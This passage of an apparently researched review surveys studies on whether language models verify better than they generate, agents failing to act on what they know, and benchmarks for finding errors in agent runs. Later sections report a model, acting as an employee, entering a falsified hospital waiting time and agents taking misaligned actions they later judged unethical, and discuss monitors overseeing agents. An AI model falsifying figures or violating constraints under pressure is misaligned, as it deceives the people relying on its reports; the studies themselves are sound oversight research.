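The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which had been trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. For verification, they tried reading off the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", asking it to reason and then give a score, and running a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

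On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method, even though they answered some problems correctly. In a later test of combined checks, however, the smallest Qwen-2 model (half a billion parameters) gained 3.4 points from the "Correct" method alone. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

Under some verification methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The relative gap can grow even when the judge stays the same, so its rise does not by itself show that verification improves faster than generation.

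Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, all questions are equally hard, and the judge is the one with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Of the answers the judge accepts, 46% are right, a gain of 16 points out of a possible 70, or 23%. If the model improves to 90%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 95%, a gain of just under 5 points out of a possible 10, or 47%. The relative gap roughly doubles with no change in t or f.

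Song and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the generator and the verifier separately. When they kept the generator fixed, a larger verifier produced a larger gap, which a change in the generator's accuracy could not explain. The gap shrank when they kept the verifier fixed and used larger generators. They attribute this to larger generators making subtler errors, though a stronger generator also leaves fewer errors to remove.

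Results on sudoku show how little complexity theory predicts about a particular model. The experiment used 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid, where checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from checking. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles without checking and 26% when its checks were used to filter its solutions. A model can evidently be too weak to benefit from an easy check, perhaps because it has seen few examples of anyone checking a sudoku.

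On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered only 41% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that a model either knows such a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. The later experiments with invented facts complicate this conclusion.

They also trained models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for both small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large sample of them was less likely to include a correct one. This limits how far a developer can keep improving a model using its own verdicts, at least without new information from outside.

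### Studies that found no gap

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, a paper at the AAAI conference, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They sampled several answers from a model, asked it to pick the best, and compared the accuracy of its choices with that of an answer picked at random from the same set. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, and the models ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-4-turbo. By their count, 54 of 56 comparisons showed no statistically significant gain.

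Some models did much worse than chance when choosing among their own answers. Accuracy fell from 37% to 20% for Llama-2 7B on trivia, and from 43% to 37% for the chat version of Llama-2 70B on mathematics. Neither adding more examples to the prompt nor asking for reasoning reliably helped.

The results differ for the four stronger models that Jiang and colleagues single out: the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. In 14 of the 15 comparisons involving these models, the chosen answers scored higher than the random ones. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries. They picked out these models after seeing the results, so that figure overstates the evidence. Still, a small gain that is hard to detect on a single benchmark seems more likely than no gain.

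The gains were about a point or less in most of the accuracy comparisons, partly because strong models made few mistakes. GPT-4-turbo, for instance, already solved 94% of the mathematics problems. The scoring also put the judge at a disadvantage, because the researchers treated any reply in the wrong format as a choice of the worst answer in the set. They report that this often happened in less than 5% of cases, but even a few per cent matters when the difference is about one point.

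The two studies mostly agree where their models overlap. Song and colleagues also found no gain for Llama-2 7B on mathematics and almost none on factual questions, and the largest Qwen-2 model gained only two or three points from any single method. They tested whether there was a gain and found a small one in capable models, while the other study tested whether the gain was reliable and found that it wasn't. The results still differ for the chat versions of Llama-2, which did markedly worse at mathematics when they judged. Song and colleagues worked mainly with base models and found that instruction-trained ones gave noisier results.

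West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a model that generates as well as a person will understand less than that person does. One set of tests compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers at answering questions and at picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at answering but worse at picking.

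This doesn't show that the models were worse at verifying than at generating. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of questions and picks the right option for 88%, while people score 80% and 95%. The model fits the paradox, but it could still be a useful judge of its own work. The comparison with people shows whether human experience is a good guide to what a model can do. People who can write a good summary can normally recognise one, but that experience was a poor guide to these models' abilities.

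Models' accuracy at picking the right answer depended heavily on the wrong options. On a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. Jiang and colleagues found the same effect with trivia questions. When they replaced a model's own wrong answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, its choices became much more accurate than its original answers.

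West and colleagues also asked models about text they had just written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said the friends had sketched only one. The researchers did not test people on such questions about their own writing, but assumed they would answer almost perfectly. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh and colleagues (2024) found that models scored lower at evaluating answers than at producing them, but also found cases where a model judged correctly in areas where it lacked competence.

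| Study | Wrong answers come from | The score is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | The model itself | A single answer from the model | Gains, unless the model can't do the task |
| Song and colleagues | The model itself | Its average before filtering | Gains in larger models on mathematics |
| Jiang and colleagues | The model itself | A random one of its answers | Small gains in strong models, rarely significant |
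| West and colleagues | Benchmarks or the researchers | People's scores | Models behind people on most datasets |

The results therefore conflict mostly because the experiments use different measures. A model that gains two points by filtering its own answers can also be much worse than a person at spotting subtle errors in someone else's work. The result on news summaries is more worrying for oversight, because a supervisor will often have to reject subtly wrong work.

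### Judging and doing across many models

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 15 datasets to measure these abilities across a wider range of tasks. Each model answered the questions, judged a fixed set of answers from other models, and tried to correct them. The paper calls the judging "critique", but it scored only the verdict, so in the terms used here it is verification.

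The paper reports that models which generate well also tend to judge well. Judging scores were higher than generation scores in mathematics and programming, and lower in tasks that require attention to detail, such as counting objects. This second finding is hard to interpret because judging was measured by the F1 score for wrong answers and generation by accuracy. About 52% of the answers in the benchmark were wrong, so a judge that called every answer wrong would score 68. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86, and every other model scored below 68. Some of the differences between tasks may come from the share of wrong answers in each.

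The verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt. Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, labeled 22% of the answers as wrong when prompted for a verdict alone and 5% when prompted to reason first.

Comparing different models as judges of the same answers is more informative. Lin and colleagues found that some weaker models checked a stronger model's answers almost as well as the stronger model did, or better. A weaker model may have an advantage because it doesn't share all of the stronger model's mistakes. They also found questions where a model could give the right answer and correct wrong ones, but still misjudged the answer it was asked to check.

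A correlation across models doesn't mean that training one ability will improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to generate answers did not make them correspondingly better at checking their own answers, even on the same task. Training them only to check improved their answers about as much as training them to answer did. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training only to check produced better answers than training to answer on every benchmark. If this holds for larger models, a developer who trains mainly for better answers could get a model that improves at answering more than at checking its answers.

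### Teaching models invented facts

In most of these studies, nobody knew how often a given fact had appeared in a model's training data. In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained models on those sentences alone. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and to judge statements of the fact. They used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

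In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could verify well above chance but almost always answered open questions incorrectly. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

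Verification was well above chance, so the result isn't just due to yes-or-no questions being easier to guess. But the false statements were easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, they paired an invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject that pairing using prior knowledge of malaria. A harder test would have paired an invented disease with the wrong invented cure.

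Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon could no longer produce the invented answers. Their accuracy at verifying answers fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the original facts. A model that can no longer answer a question may therefore still be somewhat useful for checking answers to it.

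Finally, they rewrote all the sentences about a fact to give a new answer, and continued training the models. The models then gave the new answer to the open question, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It isn't surprising, because the rewritten sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong. Most real updates also leave this out. For example, a newspaper that reports a new minister's appointment seldom adds that earlier articles naming the previous minister are out of date.

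This reverses the usual gap, because the model answers the open question correctly but its verdicts can't help anyone choose between two answers if it accepts both. The old answer is also much more plausible than a wrong answer about malaria. So these models verified well when the false statement was easy to reject and badly when it used to be true.

These experiments are also relevant to the missing gap in Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for generation to catch up, but this is hard to reconcile with the models answering most of the questions wrongly. A simpler explanation is that Song and colleagues asked models to choose among their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer. Filtering can't recover a right answer that a model never produces, even if the model would recognise it when someone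 else supplied it.

### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in larger commercial models, using the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families and three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get heavy media coverage; NBA basketball scores, which get less; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which get very little. For each fact they asked an open question and had the model judge both the true value and an altered one. They changed index values by up to 2% and game scores by up to ten points.

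The results followed the same order as in the controlled experiments. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more, verification improved first and generation caught up later. Generation caught up earliest for share prices and never fully did for lottery numbers.

The gap is clear for NBA games from around 2013. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and 12% of the altered ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each score, it accepts Alice's and rejects Bob's 70% of the time, and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. If they toss a coin when it accepts both or neither, Alice wins 84% of the time.

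The results differ when averaged over the three datasets. Davidson and colleagues subtract the score on open questions from balanced accuracy and get gaps of 18 to 39 points, with larger gaps in smaller models. But a judge that guesses scores 50% on balanced accuracy, so the table gives t − f, which is zero for such a judge.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | True statements accepted (t) | Altered statements accepted (f) | t − f |
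|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | −22 |

For every model except the two smallest GPT models, t − f is within two points of the share of open questions answered correctly, as you would expect if a model had learned some of the facts and guessed about the rest. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap by the paper's raw measure, 39 points, but its verdicts were less accurate than random guessing. It scored zero on open questions largely because it refused to answer many of them, whereas no model refused to give a verdict.

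The averages do not rule out a real gap at intermediate levels of coverage. For the 2013 games, t − f was 68 points, compared with 50% on the open questions. Even there, the open question is harder because it requires the exact score, whereas a model that remembers only that one team won easily can reject some of the altered scores. The evidence for a factual gap is therefore strongest for facts that appeared in the training data often enough for a model to recognise them but not to recall them. The evidence for a general gap in these models is weak.

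Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed the share of open questions that each model got right, so more reasoning didn't fill in missing facts. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more true statements (91% instead of 71%) but also more altered ones (57% instead of 46%).

The researchers looked for the multi-verse state in weekly song charts by asking models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when a different song had held it. Models were more likely to accept the false claim if the named song had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was some other song from the top ten. Agents that work with software or company records will encounter many similar claims that were true until recently.

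Asking a second company's model helps less than one might hope because the two models' errors are correlated. On share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected the same true statements 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and both accepted the same altered ones 3.3 times as often.

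## Experiments on agents that know the right action and take another

Agents sometimes fail to act on knowledge they can state correctly. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark in which language models play games, includes a short quiz on the dungeon game NetHack. In NetHack, eating rotten food can kill the player, and climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game immediately. The models knew a lot about the game, but when they played, they often ate rotten food and climbed those stairs.

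Researchers call the difference between what a model knows and what it does the knowing-doing gap. A study may count a model as knowing the right action if the model can state that action, work it out or represent it internally, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which standard the study uses.

### Working out the best move and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a bandit problem. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own unknown average. A player who sticks to the best button so far may miss a better one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm addresses this by always pressing the button with the highest score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often it is pressed.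 An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this algorithm, calculate the scores and choose a button based on them. To measure whether the model knew the right action, they counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest was the one with the highest true score. To measure how it acted, they called a press optimal if the model chose the button with the highest score, and greedy if it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

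The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model pressed the optimal button in 21% of cases and the greedy one in 58%. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere (89% correct reasoning in an appendix and 64% greedy presses in the introduction), but with any of them, the model usually worked out the right button and pressed another.

Whenever the model made a greedy press, there was still a button it had never tried. Once it has tried them all, the greedy button is also the optimal one, and the researchers count it as optimal. So this gap is mainly a failure to explore. The test of knowledge was also fairly easy, because the model could identify a top-scoring button just by noticing one it hadn't tried.

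In the paper's example, Gemma gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity, noting that it will explore those later. It then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. The action matches the stated conclusion, so the mistake is in the step from the scores to that conclusion.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for the payouts they earned. Both models lost less to bad choices, and when there were ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of them. An extra reward for trying a new button raised that share further, from about 50% to 70%. They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect because they measured better exploration in the smaller models and tested knowing and doing in the 27B model.

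Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to test separately whether an agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether the agent then did what it had said. When Wang used a program to infer the decision by matching phrases in the reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself 26.4% of the time. When the agent had to state its decision on a labelled line, the figure was 0.7%. The program had often picked out a move that the agent had mentioned but rejected.

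The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. The prompt gave the agent a rule for comparing its chance of winning with the price of staying in the hand. In one case, the rule called for a raise if the chance of winning was above 21.7%. Haiku estimated 42% and restated the rule correctly, but then called because the hand was weak. Such misapplications of the rule made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these misapplications, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of the errors of another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which more often misjudged its chance of winning.

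The rule is crude, so a cautious call may sometimes be good poker, but it still contradicts the rule the agent has just restated. Together with Gemma's example, this suggests that when an agent seems not to act on what it knows, it has often failed to draw the obvious conclusion from that knowledge.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe similar behaviour in small agents that search scientific papers. The agents correctly note that the answer is probably in another section, but repeat the same search. The researchers assume that the knowing-doing gap is the cause, and train the agent to write a plan before it starts searching.

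### Reporting a wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at a model's internal activity as well as its words. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs, and the prompt showed the whole grid each time. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose a move in each situation without reasoning.

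Researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to estimate the probability of each state the agent might be in. A state consisted of the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also fitted a model to the agent's moves to estimate how much it valued each state. They used both estimates to calculate each move's regret, the expected value lost compared with making the best move in every possible state.

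Regret is the sum of the belief-action gap and the value of better information. Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is at A and a 40% chance that it is at B. Going up is worth 1 at A and 0 at B, and going right is worth the reverse. An agent that knew where it was could always get 1. With only these probabilities, its best move is up, which is worth 0.6 on average. If it goes right instead, it averages 0.4. The regret is then 0.6, of which 0.2 is the belief-action gap (0.6 − 0.4) and 0.4 is the value of better information (1 − 0.6).

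Reasoning cut the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268 but raised the value of better information from 0.214 to 0.314. Total regret therefore fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and in states absent from the probe's training data it barely fell, from 0.700 to 0.670. The agent's moves became more consistent with the decoded belief, even though that belief became less precise.

Part of the drop in the belief-action gap may reflect a better fit of the value model for moves made with reasoning. The researchers fitted separate models to moves made with and without reasoning. On new states, the model for moves with reasoning predicted 45% of moves, while the model for moves without reasoning predicted 29%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. The higher value of information also doesn't show that reasoning made the agent less sure of its position, because the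 probe read the last three tokens before the move, when the network may have carried less information about the grid and more about the move.

Okcu and colleagues describe three decisions in which an agent chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. They picked these cases from a small set of failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They asked about the wall in a separate query, and they point out that the question may have brought out information the model didn't use when it chose.

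In a broader measurement that supports the same conclusion, the researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and asked which move it preferred. Its preference changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its reports about the current grid becoming correct or incorrect. The agent therefore rarely changed its move because it had corrected a mistake about the grid.

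Okcu and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that information can be recovered from the network, not that it is the model's belief or that it affects the choice. They also tried to change the choice directly by adding a direction associated with a particular move to the network's activity. This produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Adding one sentence to the reasoning, which said that the model's second choice was correct, switched the preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%. Other edits to the network might work better, so these results don't prove that the internal information is unused.

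### Why 98% and 45% are not on one scale

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had labelled hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45.1%). A probe trained on the doctors' labels separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper subtracts the first percentage from the second and reports a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

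The two figures measure different things. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model catches, and a model that flagged every case would get 100%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it also depends on how the model handles harmless cases, and guessing would get 50%.

For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy if ties are broken at random. Qwen's replies correctly passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, so their AUROC is (45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 = 64.8%, which is 33 points below the probe's instead of 53. In plain accuracy, the probe scores 96% and the replies score 70%, a gap of 26 points.

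Even those gaps are probably too large, because the program that parsed the replies searched for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%.

It is also doubtful that the probe measures the model's knowledge. The probe was trained on the doctors' labels and could use any clue that predicted them. Hazards made up 66% of the half of the cases that a doctor wrote, but only 6% of the other half, which were real patient messages. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe reached 96% at the network's first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the wording of the cases was probably a strong clue to the labels.

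Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by altering the model's internal activity. Their best method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously caught. This supports their warning that being able to read information from a network doesn't guarantee a way to fix its mistakes. It is weaker evidence for their statement that the model "knows that it knows" and still fails to act.

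### Predicting an opponent without beating it

Agents that work with others also have to act on what they expect the others to do. Suppose a colleague hasn't heard that a meeting has moved to another room. An agent could predict that she believes it is in the old room and will go there, yet fail to message her. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to make such predictions literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on them functional theory of mind. They argue that most tests of language models measure only literal theory of mind, because people who can predict someone's behaviour normally take it into account when they act.

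In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, and in a separate task they predicted its next move. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who always made the winning move would average 1 point a round and a random player would average 0. The table shows how far some of the players fell short of a perfect score.

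| Player | Predictions that were right | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but played little better than chance. These are old models, though, and the prediction was unusually easy for them. They are trained to continue text, so they can continue a list that repeats "rock" fifty times without understanding the opponent. Choosing "paper" requires a further inference. The instruction-trained chat versions of Llama-2 predicted slightly worse than the base versions but played slightly better.

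*DialToM* (2026) tries to build this distinction into a benchmark of conversations, with separate tasks for identifying a speaker's state of mind and for forecasting how the conversation will develop. But predicting a conversation is different from taking part in it, so a model could do well on both kinds of task and still reply badly as a participant.

### Judging a step and choosing it

Overseers mostly judge what other agents have done, so a model that acts badly might still be a good judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly, with the same six models choosing actions and judging recorded ones. One of the six, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

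As an actor, JEV completed 71% of tasks with two independent parts, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 15% of tasks in which one part had to come first, such as putting a heated mug on a table. The models often put the mug on the table without heating it.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent had reached the destination with an object that it still had to heat, cool or clean. JEV gave a total probability of 14.6% to actions that led towards the required change and 63.8% to putting the object down. When the researchers shortened the goal to "heat a mug" and left everything else the same, the probability of the required actions rose to 77.6%. All six models shifted in this direction. So the models could identify the necessary step, but an easier part of the goal distracted them from it.

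The same models then judged the first step taken from these situations in runs that went on to succeed. JEV's average score for whether the step had helped was 0.41 out of 1 when given the record only up to that step, and 0.59 when given the whole run. These two scores are comparable, and the increase shows the benefit of hindsight. The 0.41 isn't comparable with the 14.6%, because a yes-or-no score doesn't have to be shared among all the available actions.

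A judge that sees a run succeed might approve every step. In 462 other recorded runs, Liu and colleagues compared JEV's scores for steps that achieved part of the goal with its scores for steps that changed nothing. The useful steps scored only 0.05 higher when JEV was asked whether the task would succeed, but 0.36 higher when it was asked whether each action had helped. This is good evidence that JEV can recognise useful steps, although rejecting a step that does nothing is easier than rejecting a tempting mistake.

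These judgments were good enough to help train another model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks when it learned only from whether each task succeeded. It completed 82.9% when JEV's scores for each step were added as feedback, about twice the 42.9% that JEV itself completed. When JEV's predictions of whether the task would succeed were used instead, the model completed only 69.3%.

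Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a supervisor by how well it judges recorded runs, not only by how well it acts. That seems right for training and later review. Skill at judging recorded runs is less reassuring in an overseer that has to approve each action before the agent takes it, because that overseer, like the agent, doesn't know what will happen next.

### Acting against a stated judgment

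In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the actor had to plan. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested simpler, moral choices. In one scenario, a hospital will earn a bonus that protects several jobs if its average waiting time is below 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. The model either decided as Dana, the employee who enters the figure, or said what Dana should do. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, said that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 tries.

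In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could reason before judging but had to answer with a single letter when acting. Reblitz-Richardson therefore ran versions without the pressure, replacing the bonus and the threat to jobs with mundane details. The model contradicted itself less often in those, so the difference in format can't explain the whole gap.

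Newer models also take actions in longer tasks that they later judge to be wrong. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) had models judge their own runs after acting. GPT-5.5 called 14 of its 17 misaligned runs unethical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called 31 of its 35 unethical. These high rates mean little without knowing how often the models also called acceptable runs unethical. The models may also not have recognized the problem while acting, since they judged the runs afterward and agents often miss their own mistakes in long runs.

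### Missing, unused or disconnected

These results have three plausible explanations. The model may lack an ability that acting requires, it may have the ability but not use it in that situation, or it may produce the right information without basing its action on it. A useful test is to show the model its own correct statement just before it acts. If it then acts correctly, it had the ability but didn't use it in the original situation. If it still acts wrongly, either the statement doesn't affect its choice or the model can't infer the right action from it.

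A missing ability is most likely to explain the gap when the test of knowledge is much easier than the action. Rock, paper, scissors is a clear example, since a model can predict the opponent by continuing a pattern. The triage study may be another, because the probe could have picked up clues that don't help in judging a medical case. A missing ability is a poor explanation for the cold mug result, because the models chose the right step once the competing goal was gone.

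The cold mug suggests that the models had an ability they didn't use, but a simple reminder wasn't enough to bring it out. When Liu and colleagues told the models to consider possible dependencies between parts of the task, success rates changed by −2.8 to +5.2 points. Adding a worked example about a mug raised one model's success rate from 42% to 58% but lowered another's from 90% to 85%. In the moral scenarios, however, reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the models' choices closer to their own judgments.

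Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule. More reasoning may therefore make a model's actions match a stated standard better, which is an improvement only if the standard is good.

The bandit and poker results are the best evidence for a missing connection between knowing the right action and taking it, because the models already had the right information in their context. Gemma had just written that the untried buttons had infinite scores, and a model that could write out the algorithm could probably infer that infinity is more than 1.47. Telling Haiku to stop hedging removed about half of its misapplied rules without teaching it anything about poker, so much of that failure was a tendency that the prompt could change.

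These tendencies probably depend a good deal on the later stages of training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, but Reblitz-Richardson found a gap between judgment and action in the Llama model, while the test detected none in Tulu 3. A developer may therefore be able to narrow the gap without teaching a model anything new about right and wrong. In the bandit problem, training a model on records of UCB's choices made it play about as well as UCB, even when the records contained no reasoning.

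## Benchmarks that ask models to find the mistake in another agent's run

Liu and colleagues told their judges which step to assess. Someone reviewing a failed run isn't told this and may have to find one bad decision among a hundred steps. Several benchmarks now test whether language models can do this. The model reads the whole run and names the step where the run went wrong, and researchers compare its answer with the step that human annotators marked. This task is closer to critique than giving only a verdict, because the model has to point to a flaw, though it doesn't have to describe it.

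Two benchmarks from 2025 preceded the current ones. AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues, tests judges on the runs of web-browsing agents, but as Rahman and colleagues point out, the judges assess only the whole run and don't have to find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, in which judges must also identify the step. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of models with different roles. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Nobody reran the systems with the mistake corrected, so each label is an expert's opinion about what would have happened. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, which they settled by discussion.

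The best method in that study showed GPT-4o the run one step at a time until the model judged a step mistaken. This method found the decisive step 14.2% of the time on average, while random guessing would have scored 11.6%. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the run by tracing how later steps depend on earlier ones, found the exact step in 46% of the shorter runs and 29% of the longer ones, where guessing would score 19% and 4%.

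### The first mistake and the first unrecoverable one

In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3, and the annotators marked that as the decisive error. But the agent in charge of the team gave the job to an agent that specialises in files, and the work continued. At step 33 the file agent tried to read a paper it had saved, but it used a path that didn't exist, and the team never recovered from that error.

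Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, use this run to argue that the target should instead be the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover, which here is step 33. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, let a step count as the first mistake even if a later step makes up for it. The same answer could therefore be correct on one benchmark and 30 steps off on another.

Which mistake the model should find depends on how the answer will be used. A monitor that can interrupt a run should catch the first mistake, because nobody knows at step 3 whether the team will recover. A developer who wants to know why the run failed learns more from step 33.

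AgentRx, released in February 2026, consists of a benchmark built on this definition and a method for finding the critical step. The benchmark has 170 failed runs from tasks that include customer service for a shop, incidents in Microsoft's cloud, and web research. Annotators needed at least 20 minutes for a typical run. Three people independently labelled 30 runs and agreed very well, with an average kappa of 0.89.

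AgentRx turns tool descriptions, any written policies and the run so far into a list of checks. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. In the paper's example, a shop assistant tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a check that counts the options in the data the assistant received and records a violation if the numbers differ. A program carries out some checks and a language model the rest. A judge then reads the run along with the violations, which it may overrule, and picks the critical step.

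AgentRx located this step more often than the Who&When method adapted to the same task, with an average relative gain of 75%. For instance, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 42.7% on the shop runs and from 64.3% to 82.5% on the cloud incidents, though the cloud runs typically have only three steps.

Much of the improvement appears even without the checks. When Barke and colleagues gave their own judge the runs without any of AgentRx's evidence, it found the critical step in 29.9% of the shop runs and 80.2% of the cloud incidents. The best AgentRx settings added about 13 points on the shop runs, 10 on a mixed set from earlier benchmarks, and two to four on the other two sets. The checks can also mislead the judge. In one run, the agent in charge planned as though a PDF had been downloaded when it hadn't. The recorded violations pointed to a content filter that blocked the agents much later, at step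 51, and the judge chose that step instead of the earlier mistake.

A small controlled test also supports checking every step. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it had flagged the original, correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Faults inserted by a program are probably easier to recognise than those agents make themselves.

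### What TRAVERSE found

Rahman and colleagues released TRAVERSE in September 2026. It has 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps, all from agents working on real benchmark tasks:

- 600 software runs, in which agents fix reported bugs (306 contain a marked mistake);
- 721 terminal runs, in which agents operate a computer by typing commands (541 contain one);
- 102 science runs, in which agents analyse biological data (38 contain one).

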